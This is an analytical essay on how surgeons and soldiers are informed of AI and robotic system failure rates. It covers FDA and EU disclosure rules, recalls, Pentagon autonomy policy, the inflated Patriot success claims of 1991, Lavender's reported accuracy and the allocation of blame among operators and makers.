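None of these AI Act duties applies to medical devices yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 (according to the law firm Taylor Wessing) to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* gives the earlier date as August 2026, but that was the Act's general starting date. Device models already on the market before the new date will generally be exempt until their makers significantly change the design. In 2030 a hospital could therefore still be using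 an AI robot whose maker never had to declare its accuracy under the Act.

Device makers nearly obtained a larger concession. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* describes an amendment that the European Parliament adopted in March. It would have moved product laws to another part of the Act, so that the Act's requirements no longer applied directly to medical devices. Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise rejected this change, so the Act and medical device law will both apply to AI devices. Mondaq reports that machinery did get an exemption, but noted in May that it was unclear how the compromise would affect the way makers prove that their devices comply.

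The rules could change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that included the same move. If the EU adopts that part, Articles 13 and 15 would affect devices only through later rules under the device law. Surgeons would get accuracy figures only if those rules required them.

### What makers publish now

Several teams have counted what the FDA's public summaries contain. Lin and colleagues examined the summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023:

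| Item in the public summary | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Number of patients or cases in the study | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity (hit rate) | 24.0% |
| Specificity (correct rejection rate) | 22.0% |
| Number of study sites | 18.4% |
| Separate results for groups such as men and women | 8.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 6.2% |
| Any potential risk to health | 6.1% |
| Negative predictive value | 5.2% |
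| Demographic make-up of the study | 4.5% |

Predictive values, which operators need most, are among the items reported least often. Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 participants and the range was five to 374,160. If 30 of 300 patients in a study have a tumour and the device finds 27 of the tumours, the maker can report a hit rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 74% to 98%. A surgeon therefore needs to see the sample size before relying on any percentage.

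These shares somewhat overstate how secretive the makers are. The list includes devices for which sensitivity isn't a sensible measure, such as scanners that use AI to produce a cleaner image. Some makers may also print figures in a manual that they leave out of the public summary. A hospital that owns the device can check the manual, but one still choosing between devices may have to ask the maker.

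Disclosure has improved in some respects. Summaries assessed bias between groups of patients for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared later. The share of devices with results on effectiveness rose from 23.8% to 35.8%. But the share with safety assessment results, which operators need at least as much, fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Forty-nine of the devices' summaries (29.2%) gave both sensitivity and specificity, 43.5% gave the sex of the patients studied, and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. Each of these details was still missing from most summaries three years after the FDA and its partners issued principles of good practice for machine learning.

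For 28 of the 168 devices, the summary mentioned a predetermined change control plan. Under such a plan, the FDA agrees in advance to certain software changes, which the maker can introduce without a new application. This lets makers correct faults faster, but the software a surgeon uses may have changed since the tests described in the summary.

Good accuracy in a test doesn't guarantee that patients do better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Nine of those trials reported results for any subgroup, and three had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The team found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so it probably missed some. It also acknowledges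 that missing publications don't prove poor oversight and that the FDA monitors devices in ways the public can't see, but surgeons can't use evidence that only the FDA has read.

Disclosure does not seem to be better in Europe. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites a study that found peer-reviewed evidence of performance for only 36 of 100 AI products on the European market. The EU requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in its highest risk class, so surgical robots generally don't need one.

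Most of these numbers describe software that reads images. Radiology accounted for 77% of the devices Lin and colleagues counted and 74% of those Almarie and colleagues counted. Only two of the 49 surgical robots had machine learning in their FDA submissions, so the counts are at best indirect evidence about robots. The best available figure for robots is the 39% that had clinical testing data.

### Reports, recalls and safety notices

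Once a robot is in use, its American maker generally has 30 days to report to the FDA a death or serious injury that the robot may have caused. The maker must also report a malfunction that is likely to cause such harm if it happens again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries, but need not report malfunctions that hurt nobody. If a robot's arm freezes and the surgeon finishes safely by hand, the FDA may never learn of it unless someone tells the maker. The EU gives makers 15 days to report most serious incidents, and less for deaths and serious threats to public health.

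A surgeon can search the FDA's database of these reports, but she can't calculate a failure rate from it because it doesn't include the number of operations. The FDA also lets makers of some devices group similar malfunctions into a single summary, so one entry may cover many failures. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for summary reporting.

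When a maker decides to correct or withdraw a device to reduce a risk to health, it must tell the FDA within ten working days. The FDA calls this a recall even if the maker only sends a software update and the hospital keeps the machine. The maker notifies its customers, and the hospital then has to tell the surgeons. This step can fail, as it may have with the warning to Patriot crews in 1991.

In Europe the equivalent message is a field safety notice. The Medical Device Regulation requires it to explain the malfunction and the risks clearly, "without understating the level of risk", and to state what users should do. This is the best disclosure rule in either system, because makers must tell users both what is wrong and what to do about it. The Therac-25's maker would have broken this rule when it wrote to hospitals telling them to disable a key but did not describe the danger. National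 regulators also publish these notices on their websites, so surgeons can read them even if their hospital has lost its copy.

By August 2024, makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied, and half of these recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation. European regulators had published 179 safety notices on 39 devices. Ren and colleagues found neither an adverse-event report nor a safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so a surgeon who watched only those two sources would have missed many of the recalled devices. Some reports or notices may have been overlooked because the same product can go by different names in different countries.

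Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, as a robot does, compared with 2.1% of devices that were software alone. They also recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Most of this second difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues took other features into account, so it is a weaker reason to ask for a study before buying than the raw percentages suggest. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely.

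The most common problems among the 43 recalled devices were with how people used them, which affected 12 devices. Better instructions might have prevented some of these. But "use problem" is a convenient label for makers, and readers of the report can't always tell whether the surgeon ignored a clear warning or never received one. Lin and colleagues list one recall for missing precautionary statements and another for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment, so makers sometimes recall devices because of what they told users or how often the device was wrong.

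### Why makers might publish less

Makers can fairly cite trade secrets as a reason not to publish a network's design or the source of its training data, which a competitor could copy. Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold error rates, because a competitor who learns that a robot misses its planned cut by more than a millimetre in one operation in 200 still doesn't know how to build the robot. Some makers evidently find disclosure acceptable, since 28.4% of the devices cleared from 2021 onwards had test or validation data online, compared with 1.6% of earlier ones.

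Another objection is that results depend on the surgeon. If patients have complications in 2% of operations with one robot and 4% with another, the first robot may be in hospitals with more experienced surgeons. For robots that only follow the surgeon's hands, a maker could fairly refuse to publish a complication rate as a measure of the robot. But the maker could still publish how often an arm stopped, an instrument broke or the surgeon had to finish without the robot. The objection is also weaker for robots that do more by themselves. When a robot mills bone to a plan, engineers can measure how far the cut departed from the plan, regardless of which surgeon supervised.

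Published figures can also mislead people who compare them. Suppose two programs look for bleeding in the brain. The first finds 95% of large bleeds and 70% of small ones, and its maker tests it only on large bleeds. The second finds 96% of large bleeds and 80% of small ones, and its maker tests it on equal numbers of each. The published hit rates are 95% and 88%, so a hospital would probably buy the first, although the second is better at finding both kinds.

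This is the most serious of the three objections, because disclosing the figures penalises the maker who tested more honestly. But the hospital needs to know what was in each test, and ideally to see both programs run on the same cases, so withholding both figures wouldn't help it. Under the AI Act, the Commission is to encourage common benchmarks and methods of measurement. Until these exist, a hospital can run competing programs on its own past scans, where it already knows most of the answers. It can't do this with surgical robots, so there it depends more on makers using common definitions of failure.

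A hospital can refuse to buy an expensive robot unless the maker discloses its failure figures and agrees to report changes to them promptly, even if the law does not require this. Large hospital groups could probably insist on these terms. A small hospital has less bargaining power, though its surgeons may need the figures more because they do fewer operations with the robot.

### What patients hear

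Patients usually learn about a robot from the surgeon who asks for their consent. Doctors generally have to explain the significant risks of an operation, but neither the FDA's general labelling rules nor the AI Act gives patients a right to know the robot's failure rate. The AI Act requires some organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for a separate list of uses, such as hiring. The duty does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device.

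In Europe, instructions for use must include the information about remaining risks that doctors should pass on to patients. This requirement is useful only if the maker includes the information and the surgeon reads it. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, but patients may still not learn how often the AI is wrong.

A determined patient could look up the device on the FDA's website, but the summary there is written mainly to show that one device is equivalent to another. Only 6.1% of the summaries that Lin and colleagues examined mentioned any potential risk to health. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (2026) says that the summaries may also not explain who is responsible for dealing with harm or how people affected can seek a remedy. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why FDA Must Increase Transparency of Medical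 Devices Powered by Artificial Intelligence* argues that better information about how makers develop these products and what limitations the products have could help patients and doctors make informed decisions.

A patient's decision could depend on how often the robot has failed in operations like hers, what happened to those patients, and whether her surgeon could finish without it. She doesn't need everything a surgeon needs, such as a list of error codes. Her surgeon might tell her, for example, that the robot stopped in six of the hospital's last 400 such operations and that the team completed all six by hand. The hospital can supply these numbers from its own records even if the maker publishes nothing, as long as staff also record the failures that did no harm.

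## What are soldiers told about the reliability of their weapons?

Soldiers mostly depend on their commanders to tell them how a weapon fails. They have little like the public databases, incomplete as those are, where surgeons and patients can look up a robot. US rules require extensive testing and call for operators to understand a weapon's limits, but they do not require anyone to give operators a failure rate.

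### What the Pentagon asks for

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets on their own once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

Both kinds must go through developmental testing, in which engineers check the weapon against its design, and operational testing, in which troops use it in conditions meant to resemble war. The tests must account for an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The directive's definition of failure also covers jamming, decoys and human error, so testers can't dismiss a lost engagement just because the hardware worked.

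The directive calls for the armed services to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but sets no maximum failure rate. It makes a senior research official responsible for overseeing minimum reliability thresholds.

The services must train operators and commanders to understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. They must also certify that operators have had training. A service could meet these requirements by teaching crews that a system sometimes mistakes aircraft for missiles, without telling them how often.

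The weapon's controls must also give "transparent feedback on system status". This would have helped the Patriot director who in 2003 ordered launchers into ready status without realising that one would fire. But status is different from reliability, because a display can correctly show that the radar is working and the launcher is armed while the computer is misidentifying the target.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Before approving fielding, the officials must verify that testers have assessed reliability in realistic conditions and that crews have adequate training material on the weapon's limits. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, which probably include Patriot. Both kinds still require testing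 and training.

The line between the two kinds can depend on policy rather than engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a commentary from July 2026, gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to attack. In that case, the operator is the main protection against attacking a misidentified target and badly needs to know how often the drone's target recognition is wrong.

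The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early November.

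### Fewer independent testers and faster approval

The reliability figures given to a crew are only as good as the tests behind them. Congress created the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation in 1983 so that somebody outside the services would judge whether weapons worked. Under the directive, the office approves test plans for the largest programmes and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size, arguing that much of its work duplicated what others did. This leaves fewer people to challenge an optimistic figure before it reaches a manual, though it does not prove that testing has got worse.

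Other changes bring testing closer to the people who want the weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth ordered work on a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment, and that a Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Troops might then find faults early enough for developers to fix them, which did not happen with Patriot. But the organisation evaluating the drones would also be under pressure to deploy them, so an outside office should still see the raw results.

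The Pentagon is also speeding up approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September memo that requires officials to issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the weapon. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November.

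The concern about delay is reasonable, because a base waiting for a better-tested weapon has to face enemy drones without it. Under the memo, delivering equipment counts as success only if operators are trained to use it lawfully and safely. But an interim approval means crews use the weapon before all the paperwork, and perhaps some of the testing, is complete. They should get the weapon with a list of the conditions in which nobody has tested it.

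Developers may not always plan to keep measuring a system once it is in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage this.

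Ten officials can't represent more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the guidelines was also understaffed, with three of its ten authorized posts filled by February.

### Drone boats that stalled and collided

Operators need to hear about failures like those in recent tests of American naval drones. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California, and that while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from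 another company.

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software had failed in a Navy exercise that May. In a report after the exercise, sailors had warned that lives would be at risk unless the problems were fixed. The newspaper also reported that an Anduril interceptor drone had started a fire of about 22 acres during a test in Oregon. Anduril replied that such failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

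Anduril has a point, because a test programme without failures may be too easy, and these boats had not yet gone to war. The reports also don't give a failure rate, since they leave out the number of successful runs. They would still be useful to a crew. A sailor who knows that a stalled boat may suddenly accelerate can stay out of its path and wait to attach a towline until someone has cut its power. The support-boat captain needed to know this even though he wasn't operating the drone.

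### Legal review and the UN talks

Before an army adopts a new weapon, its lawyers may also need to know how often it fails. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews.

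Reliability matters to these reviews because the law prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target. Suppose a drone that hunts missile launchers mistakes one lorry in 200 for a launcher. A lawyer might approve it for empty desert but reject it for a city, where it would pass thousands of lorries. That restriction works only if the commander knows about it. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its review, and does not mention telling operators what the review found.

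International talks have not filled this gap. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 their expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and how long and where it operates, and give operators appropriate training and instructions. The agreement is not binding and sets no standard of reliability or predictability.

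The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security reported in July that governments had made modest progress but still disagreed about which weapons the term covers. Governments will find it hard to agree on a standard for predictability until they settle that definition. Such a standard also matters less to a crew than whether its army passes on the test results, which any government could do without a treaty.

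### From the test range to the crew

Several people decide what to do with a test result before it reaches a crew. If the test finds a fault, the programme office may ask the contractor to fix it, accept the risk, or restrict how the weapon is used. The training school then turns that decision into a procedure, so the crew may be taught a rule without being told the error rate that led to it.

Under the Army's Patriot manual, crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Crews can choose manual or automatic mode against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic.

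This rule is sensible, but it depends on the computer's classification of targets, which went wrong in 2003. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A crew that followed the new rule and believed the computer could have engaged both aircraft in automatic mode. To use the rule safely, the crew also has to know that a target classified as a missile may be a friendly aircraft, and when this is most likely.

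Brookings cites a Defense Science Board count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the Iraq war. If the Patriot system had tracked every sortie and misclassified one in 1,000 as a ballistic missile, it would have reported about 41 false missiles alongside the nine real attacks. A crew expecting heavy missile fire could reasonably have trusted an alert, even though most alerts would have been false with so few real attacks.

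Some of what the testers know appears only in the classified report. The Pentagon's test office publishes an annual report, but since the 2021 edition it has put some findings in a version with restricted circulation. Crews may be allowed to see such material, but it helps them only if somebody sends it to them in a form they can use. Directive 3000.09 makes exports subject to the rules on disclosure to other countries, so an ally may buy a weapon without being told everything the American crews know about it.

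The contractor may also hold information that the army lacks, such as which vehicles appeared in the training images. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), a commentary by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic in Small Wars Journal, describes a hypothetical program whose training images showed Soviet-built T-72 tanks only as enemy vehicles. The program would label an ally's T-72 hostile with high confidence. Soldiers fighting beside that ally would need to know about this gap in the training data, but the army can't tell them if the contractor hasn't disclosed it. Ruzic proposes that contracts require suppliers to document where their data came from.

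He also writes that programme managers can read about weaknesses found by a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make the system fail, and still field the system as an "acceptable risk". He gives no example, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. Accepting a risk may be right if the alternative is to send soldiers out with nothing. But whoever accepts it should tell the soldiers what the red team found, because they will face the risk.

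Ruzic proposes that targeting displays show a calibration error as well as a confidence score, such as "92% confident" with an error of 15 points either way. That range would extend to 107%, which is impossible, and few operators could do much with it in seconds. His other suggestions are more practical. A display could show when its sensors last updated and which vehicle types nobody has verified, so that an operator who sees "allied T-72s not tested" knows what to check. Battalion and brigade commanders could also have clear authority to switch the software off.

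After an accident, the American services generally conduct a safety investigation separate from any legal one and keep some of its evidence confidential so that witnesses will speak frankly. This can help crews a good deal, because the service can circulate the lessons quickly without publishing who said what. It works less well when the fault lies in a weapon that several services or countries use, because each may keep its findings to itself.

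### The Patriot success rates of 1991

Armies have also given out figures that were much too high. During the 1991 Gulf War, American officials claimed that Patriot had destroyed every Scud it engaged. The House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* traces how the official figure later fell. The table's last column shows what each figure would mean if Patriot engaged all ten incoming warheads in an attack.

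| Claim | Share destroyed | Warheads getting through, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials during the war | 100% | 0 |
| Testimony to Congress after the war | 96% | 0.4 |
| Later official figures | 80%, then 70% | 2, then 3 |
| Army in 1992, at most | 52% | 4.8 |
| Army in 1992, with high confidence | 25% | 7.5 |
| Committee's reading of the Army's best evidence | 9% | 9.1 |

The figures did not all measure the same thing. At the committee's hearing in April 1992, the Army claimed that Patriot had hit 70% of the Scuds it engaged in Saudi Arabia and 40% of those in Israel, but a hit did not necessarily destroy the warhead, which was the main danger to people below.

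Part of the error came from the Patriot system itself. A Patriot missile explodes near its target and sprays it with fragments, but the system could not detect whether the fragments had hit anything. It recorded a "probable kill" when the missile detonated near the point where the computer expected the Scud to be. The Army acknowledged that the fuse could go off at up to six times the maximum distance for a likely kill and the computer would still record a success.

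Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, told the committee that the fragments spread out like shotgun pellets, so the chance that one hits falls with the square of the distance. At three times the distance the chance is nine times lower, and by the same rule it is 36 times lower at six times the distance.

The Scuds also broke up as they fell, which filled the radar with false targets. The committee found that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched went after debris or other false targets. Crews saw explosions in the sky and a "probable kill" on the screen, so they had good reason to believe they were succeeding. According to the defence analyst Reuven Pedatzur, batteries in Israel reported hits on the first day against missiles that went on to explode on the ground. Operators can't learn a machine's failure rate from experience if the machine reports its failures as successes.

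The Army had two main documents to support its claim of about 70%, but GAO found that neither supported it. One was a spreadsheet based on telephone calls to units in the Gulf and offices in the United States. In several places, it listed more warheads destroyed by Patriot operators than missiles launched. The officer who compiled it said he had meant it only to keep himself and his colleagues informed.

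The other document, a study of damage on the ground, relied on one engineer who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia. It covered only about a third of the engagements there. He reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, and by then people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris.

That study counted a warhead as destroyed in the air unless someone had found damage from it on the ground. But Scuds often did no damage anyway, because some fell in the sea or the desert and others failed to explode. If Patriot fired at ten Scuds and missed them all, but six landed harmlessly, this method would give it a success rate of 60%. Comparing these results with those for Scuds that nobody had fired at would have exposed the mistake. The committee noted that some of those had also broken up and landed as duds.

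Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, was one of Patriot's defenders. He argued that a Scud warhead carried enough explosive to demolish most houses, so if dozens fell around cities without doing that much damage, something must have been stopping them. This is fair evidence that many warheads did not explode where people lived, but it doesn't show that Patriot was the reason.

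Postol studied video of about 25 attempted interceptions and judged that Patriot missed by hundreds of metres or more in all but two to four. Peter Zimmerman, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, replied that video records a frame every thirtieth of a second, in which time a Scud travels 35 metres, so the picture will show the explosion behind the Scud even if it was on target. At that frame rate, viewers can't tell a hit from a narrow miss. But the gap between frames doesn't explain apparent misses of hundreds of metres, since a Scud takes almost six frames to travel 200 metres.

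General Jay Garner, testifying for the Army, argued that it had collected the best data it could in "a war, not a test range". The Army called Patriot's performance miraculous while admitting that it had no scientific proof of success. The war explains why the data were poor, but poor data can support only a wide range rather than a figure of 96%. The Army's assessment team also included staff from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, which the Army had paid $520,000 for analysis.

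The committee's low figure is also uncertain. It found a "strong case" for 9% but accepted, on weaker evidence, that the true share could be higher. An analyst at the Congressional Research Service concluded that, by the Army's own method, Patriot might have destroyed one warhead. GAO's *Desert Shield and Desert Storm Reports and Testimonies* (1994) states that Patriot was less effective than first reported and that no data exist to determine its success rate. GAO's conclusion is the safest, and it means the Army had no basis for any of its early percentages.

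The committee warned that soldiers in a later war might rely on Patriot to destroy almost every missile when it might miss almost all of them. The danger is greatest for people who don't operate the system. A commander who believes the 96% figure may put a barracks near a likely target or let troops sleep through an alert. If the true figure is 9%, he should disperse the troops and build shelters, because the crew can do little about a missile that Patriot physically cannot hit.

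This can happen without anyone lying. The committee thought that President Bush and General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American forces, probably did not know their claims were false. Both were near the top of the chain through which a correction would have had to pass.

### Accuracy claims for targeting software

Some software only suggests people or buildings to attack. It isn't a robot, but the officer who approves its suggestions, like a robot's operator, needs to know how reliable it is. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Army staff had reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90% correct.

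This would be a positive predictive value. At 90%, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be wrongly marked. But the figure measured how many of the marked people were affiliated with a militant group, a looser test than whether the law allowed an attack on them. One source said the number of people on the list varied with how the army defined a member of Hamas. If the army loosened that definition after the check, the 90% figure no longer applied.

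The Israeli military denied the report's central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must check each target independently. No outsider has verified the 90% figure or the sources' account of how officers used it.

If the sources are right, the officers knew the error rate and checked less because of it. They described spending about 20 seconds on a target, often just to confirm that it was a man. The army had approved wide use of the lists after the sample check. So an accuracy figure can do harm when commanders treat it as permission to skip the checks that would catch the remaining errors. It would have been safer to tell officers which kinds of people made up the 10% wrongly identified, such as men who had inherited a militant's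 telephone, and have them look for those.

Public figures for American systems are scarce. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. The drop in accuracy between clear weather and snow is more useful to an operator than either number alone. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, said that an experimental target-recognition program was right about 25% of the time when given an unfamiliar view, although its confidence suggested it would be right 90% of the time.

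More recent claims tend to favour the machines. The Air Force announced in 2025 that in an experiment on planning attacks, the best software produced workable plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for human teams. The 97% comes from the best of several programs, so it overstates how well the software did overall. It also measures planning against a simulated enemy, not identifying targets correctly. An officer who remembers only the 97% could easily assume it applies to identifying targets too.

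Reliability figures will matter more if people move from giving orders to watching the software. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. In the new text, the military anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. It also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon maintains that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

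The revised doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Officers can presumably read the new one, so the lack of a public release mostly affects outsiders who might ask how accurate the software must be before a human's role is reduced to monitoring it.

### When secrecy is a good reason

An enemy who learns how a weapon fails can make it fail more often. The air-defence system imagined earlier misses 20% of aircraft from one direction, but only 1% of all attackers. Once an enemy discovers the weakness and attacks only from that direction, the system misses 20% of all attackers.

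Telling the crews helps if they can do something about it. Suppose that by watching the weak side more closely they can halve the misses there, to 10%. While the enemy remains ignorant, the overall miss rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. But every crew member who knows the secret may be captured or may talk, and if the enemy finds out, the miss rate is 10%. If L is the chance that the enemy learns of the weakness from the crews, the expected miss rate after telling them is

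0.5% × (1 − L) + 10% × L

This is below 1% only if L is less than about 5%. With hundreds of crew members in a long war, a general could reasonably expect the chance of a leak to be higher than that, and so keep quiet.

The result changes if the enemy might discover the weakness anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this under silence, perhaps because enemy pilots notice which of them survive. The expected miss rate under silence is then 2.9%, since the unprepared crews would miss 20% of attackers if the enemy found out. Telling the crews is better as long as the enemy's chance of knowing then stays below about 25%. An army should therefore be more willing to tell its crews the longer a weapon has been in combat.

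The need for secrecy is a better reason to keep weapon failures from the public than from operators. Armies already trust crews with secret frequencies and identification codes. They can also often give crews the remedy without the technical explanation. An Iraqi spy who read "Restart every eight hours" would have learned that something went wrong with Patriot when it ran for a long time, but much less than from an account of the clock error and the shifting range gate. Crews need some reason to take the instruction seriously, and "or you may lose all targets" would have been enough.

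Neither of the known Patriot faults gave the enemy much to exploit. To use the clock error, Iraq would have had to know how long a particular battery had been running, and the crew could clear the error in 90 seconds. Patriot also sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles, which was dangerous mainly to the coalition. In their accounts of these failures, neither GAO nor Hawley cites secrecy as the reason crews lacked a proper warning.

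Operators can do nothing about some weaknesses, such as a radio frequency at which a jammer blinds a drone after launch. Knowing the exact frequency helps the operator little, and the enemy could learn it from a captured manual. But the commander who plans the mission needs to know that jamming may stop the drone, because he can send a different weapon or plan the attack so that it can succeed without the drone.

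An army might also exaggerate a weapon's success to discourage an enemy or calm a frightened city. That could save lives, but the army would still need to keep a record of the true figure and give it to the commanders who decide where soldiers sleep. The Army could not do this in 1991 because it did not have a true figure.

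## Who is responsible when an operator was, or was not, warned?

In the case of the civilian building, Theodorou and colleagues ask whether to blame the robot for being unreliable or the overseer for trusting it. They note that Britain's Principles of Robotics make the operator and owner at least ethically responsible. But an overseer whom nobody had warned about the robot's errors seems less to blame than one who knew what to expect. Some people therefore think it is fair to blame overseers only if they were warned. Others suspect that warnings mainly help makers and commanders pass the blame on.

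### Fair blame and shifted blame

The argument from foresight is that people are responsible for a harm only if they could have expected and avoided it. Operators usually can't expect a machine's rare errors unless someone tells them, because few will have seen one. So if nobody told the operator, responsibility lies with whoever knew or should have known of the fault and did not pass it on.

Ignorance of a robot's errors excuses an operator only if the operator could not reasonably have found out about them. A surgeon who never opens the manual could have learned about the errors it describes. The Patriot crews of 2003 had much less chance to foresee that their system might mistake an aircraft for a missile, because their trainers had taught them to trust it without question.

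The argument from control starts from the premise that responsibility should match control. Designers, managers and commanders decide much of what an automated machine does, yet after an accident people tend to blame the operator, who was closest to it. A warning makes it easier to blame the operator, because the maker can point out that the operator knew the risk. The best-known name for this tendency, the "moral crumple zone", comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

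Elish, an anthropologist, wrote about public perceptions of blame in automation generally, not about legal liability or warnings in particular. In her closest example of a warning, Elon Musk said in 2015 that drivers using Tesla's Autosteer could almost take their hands off the wheel, but that they must keep them there and remained responsible. The warning was accurate, but following it required constant attention, which people supervising automation are bad at giving.

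One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

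Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25. Few people blamed its operators, who could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. She adds that by the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced the fault to the maker.

The two arguments are compatible if an operator is responsible only when she both knew of a danger and could do something about it. They conflict when a maker treats a warning alone as enough to make her responsible. An operator who learns of a fault but has no time to act on it may be worse off than if she had not been warned, because she can no longer say she didn't know and still has no control over the outcome. Blaming her for ignoring a warning also doesn't clear a maker that could have removed the fault, since several people can be responsible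 for the same death.

### A surgeon who was warned

In American law, a maker generally has to warn people about the dangers of its product. Under the learned-intermediary rule, courts usually let the maker of a medical product meet its duty to patients by warning the doctor, who is expected to understand the product, know the patient and decide what the patient should hear. The rule works only if the doctor has useful information and a real choice of treatment.

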